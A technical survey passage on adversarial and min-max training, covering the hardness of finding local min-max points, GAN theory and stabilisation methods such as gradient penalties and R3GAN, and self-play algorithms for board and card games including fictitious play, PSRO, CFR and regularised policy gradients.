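No efficient algorithm is likely to find a point where both learners can settle in every smooth game. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) study games where each player picks numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff need not be convex or concave in either player's choice. They show that it is PPAD-hard to find a point where, judging by the gradients, neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own choice. This is a weaker requirement than a true local min-max point, but meeting it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game that is not zero-sum. No algorithm can do it in time polynomial in 1/ε and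 the size of the game unless every problem in the class PPAD has an efficient solution.

Earlier hardness proofs needed constraints that tie the players' choices together, a condition most training games do not meet. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that with such constraints, the problem can be hard even for a bilinear payoff. The 2026 result removes the need for them. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) addresses the two-dimensional case with CLS, a smaller class that captures how hard it is to find a point where ordinary gradient descent stops.

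Bernasconi and Castiglioni connect their result to cycling. A single learner that minimises a loss can use that loss to measure progress, because it falls with every sufficiently small step until the learner can no longer improve. Two opposed learners have no such measure in general, since a step that helps one hurts the other. But hardness results describe the worst case, and a particular training game may be much easier. If the payoff is concave in the adversary's choice, many algorithms find approximate solutions in polynomial time, even when the solver's side is not convex.

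## What did generative adversarial networks show about a learned opponent?

The generator in a GAN never receives real samples. It learns about the data only by adjusting to the judgments of its opponent, the discriminator. GANs gave researchers a decade of experience with large networks that learn from an adversary that is still learning.

### The 2014 objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed the payoff

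V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real sample, z is the random noise, G(z) is the sample the generator makes from z, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is real. The discriminator maximises V by giving real samples values near 1 and generated ones values near 0, while the generator minimises V.

We can find the discriminator's best response one point at a time. Let p be the distribution of the real data and q the distribution of the generator's samples. A point x contributes p(x)·log D(x) + q(x)·log(1 − D(x)) to the payoff. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero when

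D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If real and generated samples arrive in equal numbers, this is the share of samples at x that are real. To see what the generator then faces, let m = (p + q)/2 be the average of the two distributions and put D* back into the payoff:

max_D V = −log 4 + KL(p, m) + KL(q, m)

The two KL terms add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q. This divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. The generator therefore minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence when the discriminator plays its best response, and the only optimum is q = p. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere.

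Suppose half the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, but the generator makes only cats. The best discriminator assigns each cat picture a 1/3 probability of being real and each dog picture a probability of 1, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions is 0.22 nats.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that q converges to p if the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and small updates change q directly. In practice, the updates change a network's weights instead, and fully training the discriminator at every step would take too much computation. In their experiments, they updated the discriminator once for each generator update. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out that with an imperfect discriminator, the generator minimises only a lower bound on the divergence. The generator can then improve its payoff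 without getting closer to the data.

### Why the usual loss is not zero-sum

Early in training, generated images are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. Suppose it gives one of them a probability D = 0.001 of being real. The discriminator computes D from a raw score, the log-odds that the image is real, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that score has size D. The generator's learning signal is therefore weakest for its worst images, and for this one it is about 0.001.

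Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The slope then has size 1 − D, or 0.999 for the same image, where D = 0.001. This non-saturating loss became common in practice. The equilibrium is the same, but the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two players' losses do not add up to a constant. The discriminator's loss on that image is 0.001 and the generator's is 6.9, whereas both are 0.69 when D = 1/2. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives a practical rather than theoretical reason for the change, which is to make sure that a losing player still has a strong gradient. The minimax theorem does not cover the resulting game.

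### When the discriminator is too good

Arjovsky and Bottou's *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) traced the weak gradients to the geometry of the data. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image can reach only a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a space of 12,288. Strong evidence indicates that real images also lie near a low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any sizeable area, so a perfect discriminator exists even when the generated images look excellent.

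The perfect discriminator outputs 1 around almost every real image and 0 around almost every generated one. It is flat in both places, so its gradient gives the generator no direction in which to improve. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 however close the surfaces containing the real and generated images are. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if a discriminator's outputs and slopes are within ε of the perfect one's, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than M·ε/(1 − ε), where M depends on how sharply the generated images respond to the generator's weights.

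They tested this on DCGAN, a standard image GAN, after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the training data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. The generator's gradient under the original loss shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps in the best case. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew and became noisier unless the GAN had already converged. Updating the generator with this gradient made its images markedly worse.

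The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* argued that a discriminator can safely overpower the generator as long as the loss does not saturate. The DCGAN results are evidence against this, and the tutorial itself reports that extra discriminator steps usually brought no clear improvement.

One remedy is to add random noise to both real and generated images, which spreads the two distributions until they overlap. Another is to replace the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If every real sample is the number 0 and the generator always produces θ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for any θ other than 0, but the Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which falls steadily as θ approaches 0. Wasserstein GANs estimate this distance using the discriminator's raw score and limiting its slope.

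### Mode collapse and oscillation

The generator that makes only cats shows how mode collapse and oscillation are connected. Its discriminator scores dogs higher than cats, so the generator's best response is to make only dogs. The discriminator then learns to score cats higher, and the generator switches back.

Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample, called modes, in the data. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, with many images sharing the same colours or showing the same dog. The tutorial also describes a GAN trained on several clusters of points in a plane. Its generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one.

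The tutorial's explanation is that the generator's behavior depends on which player commits first. If the generator does, it has to match the data, because the discriminator will exploit any difference. If the discriminator does, the generator can put all its samples at the single point that looks most real. Simultaneous gradient steps don't enforce either order. If the players can choose any distribution and any discriminator, the game has the same value, −log 4, in both orders. But the discriminator that guarantees this value outputs 1/2 everywhere, so every generator does equally well against it, and one that makes only cats scores the same as one that matches the data.

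Arjovsky and Bottou point to the loss instead. They proved that against the best discriminator, the non-saturating loss has the same gradient as KL(q, p) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. KL(q, p) is infinite if the generator makes something that never occurs in the data. It is just 0.69 for the generator that makes only cats, and 0.11 for one that leaves out a tenth of the data and reproduces the rest in the right proportions. This loss therefore penalizes unrealistic images far more than missing ones.

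But the loss cannot be the whole explanation. According to the tutorial, GANs trained to minimise KL(p, q), which is infinite when the generator omits anything, also produce few modes. GANs also often cover fewer modes than their networks could represent, which no divergence of this kind would favour. The training process is more likely to be the main cause.

Two early remedies fit that view. One lets the discriminator compare each sample with others in the same batch, so it can recognize generated samples by their lack of variety. The other, the unrolled GAN, computes the generator's gradient through the discriminator's next few learning steps, so the generator's update accounts for how the discriminator will respond. Looking ahead ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced the loss of modes.

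### A GAN with two numbers

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, isolated the oscillation in an example they call the Dirac-GAN. Every real sample is the number 0, and the generator always produces the number θ. The discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, with positive scores meaning "generated". With f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), the payoff is

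L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0)

The generator chooses θ to minimise L, the discriminator chooses ψ to maximise it, and the only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

Suppose θ starts out positive and ψ starts at 0. The discriminator raises ψ to give the generated point a higher score, and this pushes θ down towards 0. When θ arrives there, the generator matches the data exactly, but ψ is at its largest and pushes θ onwards to the other side. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant and the players circle forever. Near the equilibrium, f has slope 1/2, so the gradient steps are

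θ_new = θ − h·ψ/2

ψ_new = ψ + h·θ/2

This is the xy game from the previous section at half speed, and simultaneous steps spiral outwards in the same way.

When θ = 0, the payoff does not depend on ψ, so training does not push the discriminator to become flat. Mescheder and colleagues argue that image GANs have the same problem on a larger scale. If the data lie on a thin surface, the discriminator can keep a slope at right angles to it without lowering its payoff, and this slope pushes a correct generator away from the data. An earlier proof showed that GANs converge near equilibrium under certain conditions, but it required distributions spread through the whole space.

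A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for having a slope. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ, so we subtract γψ²/2 from the discriminator's payoff, and its step near equilibrium becomes

ψ_new = ψ + h·(θ/2 − γψ)

Mescheder and colleagues determine convergence from the eigenvalues of this system, which give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink:

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

Without the penalty, both eigenvalues are imaginary and the motion is pure rotation. With any positive γ, the eigenvalues have negative real parts, so players that start near the equilibrium converge to it if their steps are small enough. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears. If the players start very close to the equilibrium with ψ = 0 and h = 0.1, then after 100 steps without a penalty they are 13% further from it. With γ = 0.2 they are at 41% of the starting distance, and with γ = 1 they are at 5%.

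The penalties in the previous section could shift the equilibrium, but this penalty leaves it in place if the generator can match the data, because the discriminator is already flat at equilibrium. *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty mu-Wasserstein GAN* (2018) notes that for the Dirac-GAN the penalised game converges from any starting point, not just those near the equilibrium.

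For full networks, Mescheder and colleagues define two versions of the penalty. R₁ is γ/2 times the average squared slope of the discriminator at real samples, and R₂ is the same quantity at generated samples. They prove that gradient training with either penalty converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough and takes small steps. The proof assumes, among other things, that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it.

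A popular alternative, WGAN-GP, pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0. The discriminator then keeps changing a generator that is already correct, so the method fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN. WGAN-GP has still produced good image generators, so a method can fail on this example and be useful in practice. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments, GANs also produced good images without reaching an equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues tested larger problems, including all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. In these tests, GANs without a penalty quickly suffered mode collapse, while R₁ allowed stable training.

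### R3GAN

Later image GANs, notably the StyleGAN series, combined R₁ and the non-saturating loss with a collection of poorly understood tricks. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, replaced these with a simpler design called R3GAN. It uses a relativistic loss, which pairs each generated sample with a real one:

L = E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))]

With the ordinary loss, the discriminator can separate all real samples from all generated ones with a single boundary. The generator can then succeed by moving its samples just across that boundary, even if they all end up in the same place. The paired loss depends only on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a real sample and a generated one, so the discriminator has to compare each generated sample with individual real ones. Earlier work had shown that the ordinary loss has exponentially many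 bad local minima of this kind, while the paired loss has none that correspond to missing modes, which are kinds of real data that the generator fails to produce.

A loss without bad minima can still make training cycle. On the Dirac-GAN, the real sample's score is always 0, so the relativistic payoff is f(ψθ). This differs from the original payoff only by a constant, so training follows the same circles. Huang and colleagues therefore add gradient penalties and extend the earlier local convergence proof to the new loss. The main change is that the discriminator may give real data any constant score at equilibrium, because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

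They tested the parts separately on StackedMNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common modes. A classifier identified the mode of each generated image.

| Loss | with R₁ only | with R₁ and R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary GAN | diverged | 693 modes, KL 0.927 |
| relativistic | diverged | 1,000 modes, KL 0.078 |

The KL column measures how far the generated mix of modes was from uniform. Using both penalties stabilised training, and pairing preserved the modes. R₁ alone failed because the theorem that one penalty is enough holds only near equilibrium. Early in training, a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator on generated ones, and its gradients there exploded. Varying the strength of R₁ between 0.1 and 100 did not help. But this was one dataset and one small network, and R₁ alone had worked in the larger models of Mescheder and colleagues.

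The loss accounts for only a small part of R3GAN's image quality. Huang and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares features that a pretrained classifier extracts from real and generated images. A lower score is better. On photographs of faces at 256 × 256 pixels, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 after a short training run and 12.46 once they had removed its special features. The new loss lowered the score to 11.65, and a modern network architecture lowered it further to 7.05. The loss mattered mainly because it kept training stable while they changed the architecture.

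The fully trained R3GAN had a lower FID than earlier GANs and diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. The table shows the best competitor of each kind in the paper's comparisons, leaving out GANs that use a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Brackets show how many network passes a diffusion model needs per image; a GAN needs one.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Best earlier GAN | Best diffusion model |
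|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 (StyleGAN2) | 4.98 (LDM, 200 passes) |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 2.52 (Anycost GAN) | 2.39 (EDM, 79 passes) |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1.96 | 2.42 (StyleGAN2 + ADA) | 2.48 (VP, 35 passes) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 (BigGAN-deep) | 2.23 (EDM, 79 passes) |

StyleGAN-XL, which uses a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, achieved a better FID than R3GAN on ImageNet, at 1.52. FID also relies on an ImageNet classifier, so this pretraining can lower the score without making images look better to people. On recall, a measure of diversity, R3GAN reached 0.59 on ImageNet, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

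### Why the method did not carry over to text

A GAN's generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the discriminator's output. With text, a small adjustment to the generator's weights either leaves a word unchanged or replaces it with a different one, so no gradient can pass from the discriminator back through the choice of words. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* lists three possible ways around this: training the generator by REINFORCE with the discriminator's output as the reward, using a smooth approximation to choosing a word, or having the generator produce continuous vectors that a decoder turns into words.

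Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took the first route in *SeqGAN*. Their discriminator scored complete sequences, so they estimated the reward for each word by randomly finishing the sequence several times and averaging the scores. They first trained the generator by the usual method, maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of each next word in real text.

Maximum likelihood is hard to beat for training text generators because it provides the correct token at every position, with an exact gradient. The adversarial reward is a noisy estimate from a discriminator that keeps changing, and a generator learns little from it when all its sentences are easy to reject. Researchers had still hoped adversarial training would have an advantage because the generator trains on its own output. A model trained by maximum likelihood is trained only on real text, so its early mistakes when generating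 can lead to contexts unlike those in its training data.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Caccia and colleagues, 2018) compared GANs with likelihood-trained language models and found that earlier comparisons had rewarded quality and neglected diversity. A likelihood-trained model can also trade diversity for quality by lowering its temperature setting, which makes likely words even likelier. When the researchers varied the temperature and measured both properties, likelihood-trained models outperformed the GANs at every balance of quality and diversity. The GANs' apparent advantage had come largely from a loss of variety, the text equivalent of mode collapse.

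### Where adversarial losses remain in use

Adversarial losses are still used in image and video generation mainly because a GAN can generate a sample in one pass through the network. Developers can combine this speed with the more reliable training of diffusion models by first training a diffusion model, then training it further against an adversary. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this with a video model, which then produced two seconds of video at 1280 × 720 pixels in a single pass. They used an approximate form of the R₁ penalty to keep training stable.

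Many diffusion systems that work on compressed images also use an adversarial loss as a supplement. The autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each image, often trains against a discriminator as well as on the difference between the original and the copy. The discriminator penalises blurred texture, which a pixel-by-pixel comparison tends to tolerate. Because the autoencoder has a target image for every input, the discriminator no longer has to supply all the information about the data.

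## How does self-play work in board and card games, and does the algorithm matter?

In chess, Go or poker, one network can play both sides because both players have the same task, unlike the generator and discriminator of a GAN, which each need their own network. With self-play, the learner always has an opponent of about its own strength, from its first random moves to expert play.

### Why plain self-play suits chess and Go

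The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, without human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the final result. Before each move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations, spending most of its visits on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The share of visits each move receives, m(a), is usually a better policy than the network's own probabilities. Once the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

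(z − v)² − Σ_a m(a) · log p(a)

The first term trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to choose the moves that the search selected. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

Plain self-play works well in chess and Go because both players see the whole board and take turns, so the network never needs to randomise its moves. As the network learns to judge late positions correctly, the search gives it better training targets for earlier ones. It can still play badly in positions that its own games never reach, because it doesn't train on them, and attacks on Go programs have exploited this.

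### When strategies beat one another in a ring

Self-play is harder in imperfect-information games, which have private information or simultaneous moves. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner always trains a best response to its latest version. If it starts with rock, it moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version always beats the one before, so the training record looks like steady progress, but every version also always loses to some opponent. Strategies that beat one another in a cycle like this are called non-transitive.

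Some reinforcement-learning algorithms cannot avoid this problem because they learn only deterministic policies. Policy-gradient methods can learn to randomise, but without further measures they generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically, according to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025).

A simple remedy is to train against old opponents as well. Lu and Yan (2020), in *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an experiment with competing agents in a physics simulator, where training was more stable when each agent practised against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Several older game-theory algorithms use past opponents more systematically and have convergence guarantees.

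### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each new strategy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. The table shows the first six rounds of rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock. Both players follow the same procedure, so one list of past strategies serves for both.

| Past strategies (rock, paper, scissors) | Payoff of rock | Payoff of paper | Payoff of scissors | Next strategy |
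|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | paper |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | paper |
| 1, 2, 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1/5 | 1/5 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | rock |

The latest strategy keeps cycling, but the average of the strategies approaches the equilibrium. If the player switches whenever two actions tie, the average of t strategies has an exploitability of exactly 1/t.

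Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) adapts this to large games. One network learns a best response by reinforcement learning, while a second learns to imitate the first network's average past behaviour. During training, the player usually follows the second network and sometimes the first, which it chooses with a default probability of 0.1 in the version Rudolph and colleagues used.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

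Plain averaging gives an early, poor strategy the same weight as a later, better one. Double oracle, published in 2003, instead keeps a table of the strategies found so far, solves that table as a small game, finds each player's best response to that game's equilibrium, and adds both to the table. The "oracles" are the two procedures, one for each player, that find the best responses.

Suppose both players start with only rock. The table has a single entry, so its equilibrium is for both to play rock. The best response in the full game is paper, which both players add:

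| Solver plays | against rock | against paper |
|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 |

Paper is at least as good as rock in both columns, so in the equilibrium of this table both players play paper. The best response to paper in the full game is scissors. Adding it produces the complete rock-paper-scissors table, whose equilibrium is to choose each action with probability 1/3. No response earns more than 0 against this mixture, so the algorithm stops.

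The exploitability of the three solutions was 1, 1 and 0, compared with 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the first three averages in fictitious play. Double oracle found the exact equilibrium, but its second round brought no improvement. Double oracle also leaves out bad options. A fourth action that lost to all the others would never enter the table, because it would never be a best response.

Double oracle must finish because a finite game has finitely many deterministic strategies, but that number can be very large. A player with two possible actions in each of 20 situations has about a million, and the algorithm may need many of them before exploitability falls.

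Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) replace the exact best response with a policy trained by reinforcement learning and estimate each table entry from sample games. Every round therefore requires a full training run. If each player has n policies and adds one more, the table needs 2n + 1 new entries. With 20 policies each and 1,000 sample games per entry, updating the table alone takes 41,000 games.

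### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, trained against a large population of opponents called a league. StarCraft players cannot see most of what their opponent is building, and an army that defeats one plan may lose to another, so the game has many cycles of strategies in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest rank for human players.

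The league contained agents with different goals. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to make strong, played against each other and against frozen copies of earlier agents, with more games against the opponents they often lost to. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. They only had to expose flaws that the main agents could learn to fix, and did not have to play well in general. League exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole population. DeepMind periodically saved copies of the exploiters as permanent opponents and reset many of the exploiters to their starting weights so that they would look for new weaknesses.

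AlphaStar's agents learned to imitate human games before the league began, which gave them a range of sensible strategies to start from. AlphaStar's success therefore doesn't show how well league training works on its own.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Strong poker programs use a different method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). A player's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by always choosing that action. In regret matching, the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. Suppose it plays rock against paper in the first round and loses 1. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so its regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, and it next plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If R₁ and R₂ are the two players' largest total regrets after T rounds, best responses to their average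 strategies gain at most (R₁ + R₂)/T in total. The average strategies therefore approach equilibrium if regret grows more slowly than T. CFR applies this idea separately in every situation of a game, using the counterfactual values described earlier. According to *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), CFR made superhuman play possible in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. But it needs an explicit model of the game and explores many branches in each round. For the board game Stratego, Liu and colleagues estimate that a common sampling version of CFR would visit more than 10²⁰⁰ situations per round, compared with at most 4,000 in one sampled game.

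### The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues

By 2025, researchers had published dozens of neural versions of these algorithms. Their papers usually included ordinary policy-gradient methods only as weak baselines. Most of the evidence came from small games or from matches between programs, and match results are hard to interpret when strategies are non-transitive. Leduc poker, a common test, has only 936 information states, each a record of everything a player has seen and done so far.

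Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the policy-gradient baselines had been badly tuned. To test this, they wrote software that computes a policy's exact exploitability in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. It covers five games that are about 100,000 times larger than those in which earlier work typically measured exploitability, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026).

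Four of the games are versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, played on a 3 × 3 board where players cannot see each other's pieces. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Both games have a classical version, in which a player who tries an occupied cell chooses again, and an abrupt version, in which that player loses the turn. Each of the four has between 6 and 27 million information states. In the fifth game, Liar's Dice, players roll dice in secret and make increasingly high claims about all the dice on the table.

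The study compared seven algorithms. NFSP represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle, and ESCHER represented neural versions of CFR. R-NaD is a regularised method that DeepMind had used for Stratego. The other three were generic policy-gradient methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent, described in an earlier section.

Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm and game, with three random seeds per combination, which took 5,250 runs. They then repeated the five best combinations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. New seeds matter here because the best of many results is partly due to luck. Every run lasted 10 million game steps and used networks of the same size.

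The generic methods performed about equally well, and none of the four specialised methods outperformed them. On the board games, NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close to or matched the generic methods, but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO did well only in some runs of classical Dark Hex, where the first player can always win with a deterministic strategy.

Exploitability here counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and the opponent plays each side half the time. Rudolph and colleagues plot most of their results instead of listing them, but they give figures for PSRO and for a check of their magnetic mirror descent code:

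| Game | PSRO, 10th percentile of settings | PSRO, median | Magnetic mirror descent (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | – |
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | – |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

In a game without draws, an exploitability of 0.20 means the strongest opponent wins 60% of the time, and 1.00 means it always wins. The figures for magnetic mirror descent were measured against trained opponents, which may not be the strongest possible, so the true values may be higher. They would have to be several times higher to be as bad as even PSRO's better results.

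PSRO's median result resembles the second round of double oracle in rock-paper-scissors, when a larger table had not yet reduced exploitability. Giving each best response up to 160,000 training games instead of 8,000 made the results worse. The total number of game steps was fixed, so training each response for longer may have allowed too few responses.

Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking. A near-equilibrium policy does not fully exploit weak opponents, and the generic methods usually scored more against PSRO than it did.

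### What the generic methods have in common

PPO has the three ingredients of magnetic mirror descent, although it was not designed for games. It raises the expected payoff, limits how far the policy moves in one update, and usually adds a bonus for randomness. It limits each update by comparing an action's new probability with its old one and giving no further credit once their ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the default in the study, raising the probability of a good action by more than 10% of its old value in a single update earns no extra credit.

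The bonus for randomness is the policy's entropy H(π) times a coefficient α. For n actions, the divergence from the uniform policy is

KL(π, uniform) = log n − H(π)

Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as penalising distance from the uniform policy, which is what magnetic mirror descent does with a uniform magnet.

Rudolph and colleagues found that exploitability changed drastically with the entropy coefficient. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while the defaults for PPO in seven common libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Those defaults suit single-agent tasks, where randomness mainly helps exploration and a good final policy can be deterministic. Earlier researchers who left the coefficient near its default may have been testing PPO at settings that make it cycle. The generic methods succeeded with entropy regularisation, which game theorists also use to make learning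 converge, so the result is not evidence that unregularised self-play works.

### What these games can and cannot show

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved that policy gradients are generally better. Four of their five games have the same small board and no element of chance, and all five are short. They also tested only one version of each older approach. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proposes a newer version of PSRO and reports lower exploitability than other forms of PSRO on small card and dice games. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) proposes newer versions of CFR and compares them with NFSP, older policy gradients and other neural forms of CFR, but not with PPO.

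Tuning and training length could also have affected the ranking. The researchers chose the range of settings for every method, and they expected the older methods to lose. They published all the runs and their code so that others could look for better settings. In preliminary tests, every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps, so a slower method might catch up with more training.

The comparison also covers only algorithms that learn from sampled games. When the rules are known and the game fits in memory, CFR in its original tabular form, which stores a separate strategy for every information state, is far more accurate. After 512 rounds on the three board games without a guaranteed win, standard CFR had an exploitability of 0.011 to 0.030, and an improved version called discounted CFR had 0.0004 to 0.0010. Tabular fictitious play was still between 0.10 and 0.29. These numbers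 may be twice as high as they would be on the scale above, because the software adds the gains of the two best responses instead of averaging them. If so, CFR's advantage over the neural methods is even larger.

### Later tests and a moving reference policy

*Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) compares several algorithms on a model of corporate takeovers, a three-round auction with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007 ± 0.0002 in all five runs. PPO was competitive, but its results depended on the random seed. NFSP did not converge, and a simpler policy-gradient method stopped improving near 0.37, so not all policy-gradient methods work well on this game. CFR reached 0.0069 in less time than PPG needed and would have improved further with more iterations.

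Yu and colleagues periodically replace the policy that regularisation pulls towards with the policy that training has just reached. They prove that if training converges before each replacement, the successive policies get steadily closer to a Nash equilibrium and reach it in the limit. The proof does not cover their practical algorithm, which uses neural networks and makes each replacement before training has converged. In their experiments on Leduc poker, Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the practical algorithm's exploitability was comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods.

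Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, update the reference policy continuously. After each PPO update, the reference network's weights θ_ref move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current weights θ:

θ_ref ← (1 − τ) · θ_ref + τ · θ

The PPO objective then penalizes the policy for differing from this moving average. A uniform reference policy would keep encouraging every action, however bad. The moving average drops actions the policy has stopped using but keeps a mixture of those it has recently cycled through.

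Maidment and colleagues tested this on three small games: Kuhn poker, which has three cards; Goofspiel, a card game of bidding; and rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. They also made two harder versions of each. One adds a forfeit action that is worse than any normal result. In the other, a player must walk across a grid to the square for its chosen action, and forfeits if it does not arrive in time. In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, each of the three squares is four steps away, and the player has four moves with five options each. At most 6 of the 625 possible sequences reach any one square, so a player who moves at random forfeits at least 97% of the time.

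The table gives average exploitability over 24 runs. For the uniform reference it shows the better of two schedules for weakening the penalty.

| Game | Uniform reference | Moving average, final policy | Moving average, reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| with grid | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
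| with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| with grid | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| with grid | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The moving average made no significant difference in ordinary rock-paper-scissors but helped in every other game. The grid shows why a uniform reference can fail. While the penalty is strong, the player wanders and forfeits. Once the penalty is weak enough for the player to reach a square reliably, it is too weak to keep the player mixing between squares, and the policy settles near a single action. These games are much smaller than those of Rudolph and colleagues, and an exploitability of 0.179 is still far from equilibrium. *FootsiesGym* (2026) has since applied the method to a fighting game.

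Exploration is another difficulty, and the board games hardly test it. A StarCraft player may need hundreds of coordinated actions before a strategic choice matters, and random play will rarely get that far. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games from positions recorded in skilled play. This lowered exploitability on card games with grids like those above, using the same amount of computation.

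But starting in the middle of a game can change its equilibrium when information is hidden. For example, if the recorded poker players bet only with strong cards, a learner that starts after a bet will learn to fold, although its real opponent may be bluffing. To reduce this bias, Lanier and colleagues mix recorded starts with normal ones and give the network an input that shows which kind of start was used. At test time they use only the behaviour it learned for normal starts.

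In full-sized poker, planning during play still makes a large difference. *BluffJAX* (2026) tested PPO and a value-based learner, each combined with neural fictitious self-play, in two-player Texas hold'em against ReBeL, which combines reinforcement learning with search. Both learners usually lost money overall, despite training on twice as many samples as the ReBeL baseline. The test did not include the strongly regularised PPO that had done well in the smaller games, so it does not show how much of the gap better regularisation could close without search.

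## Can a strong self-play agent still be beaten by a trained adversary?

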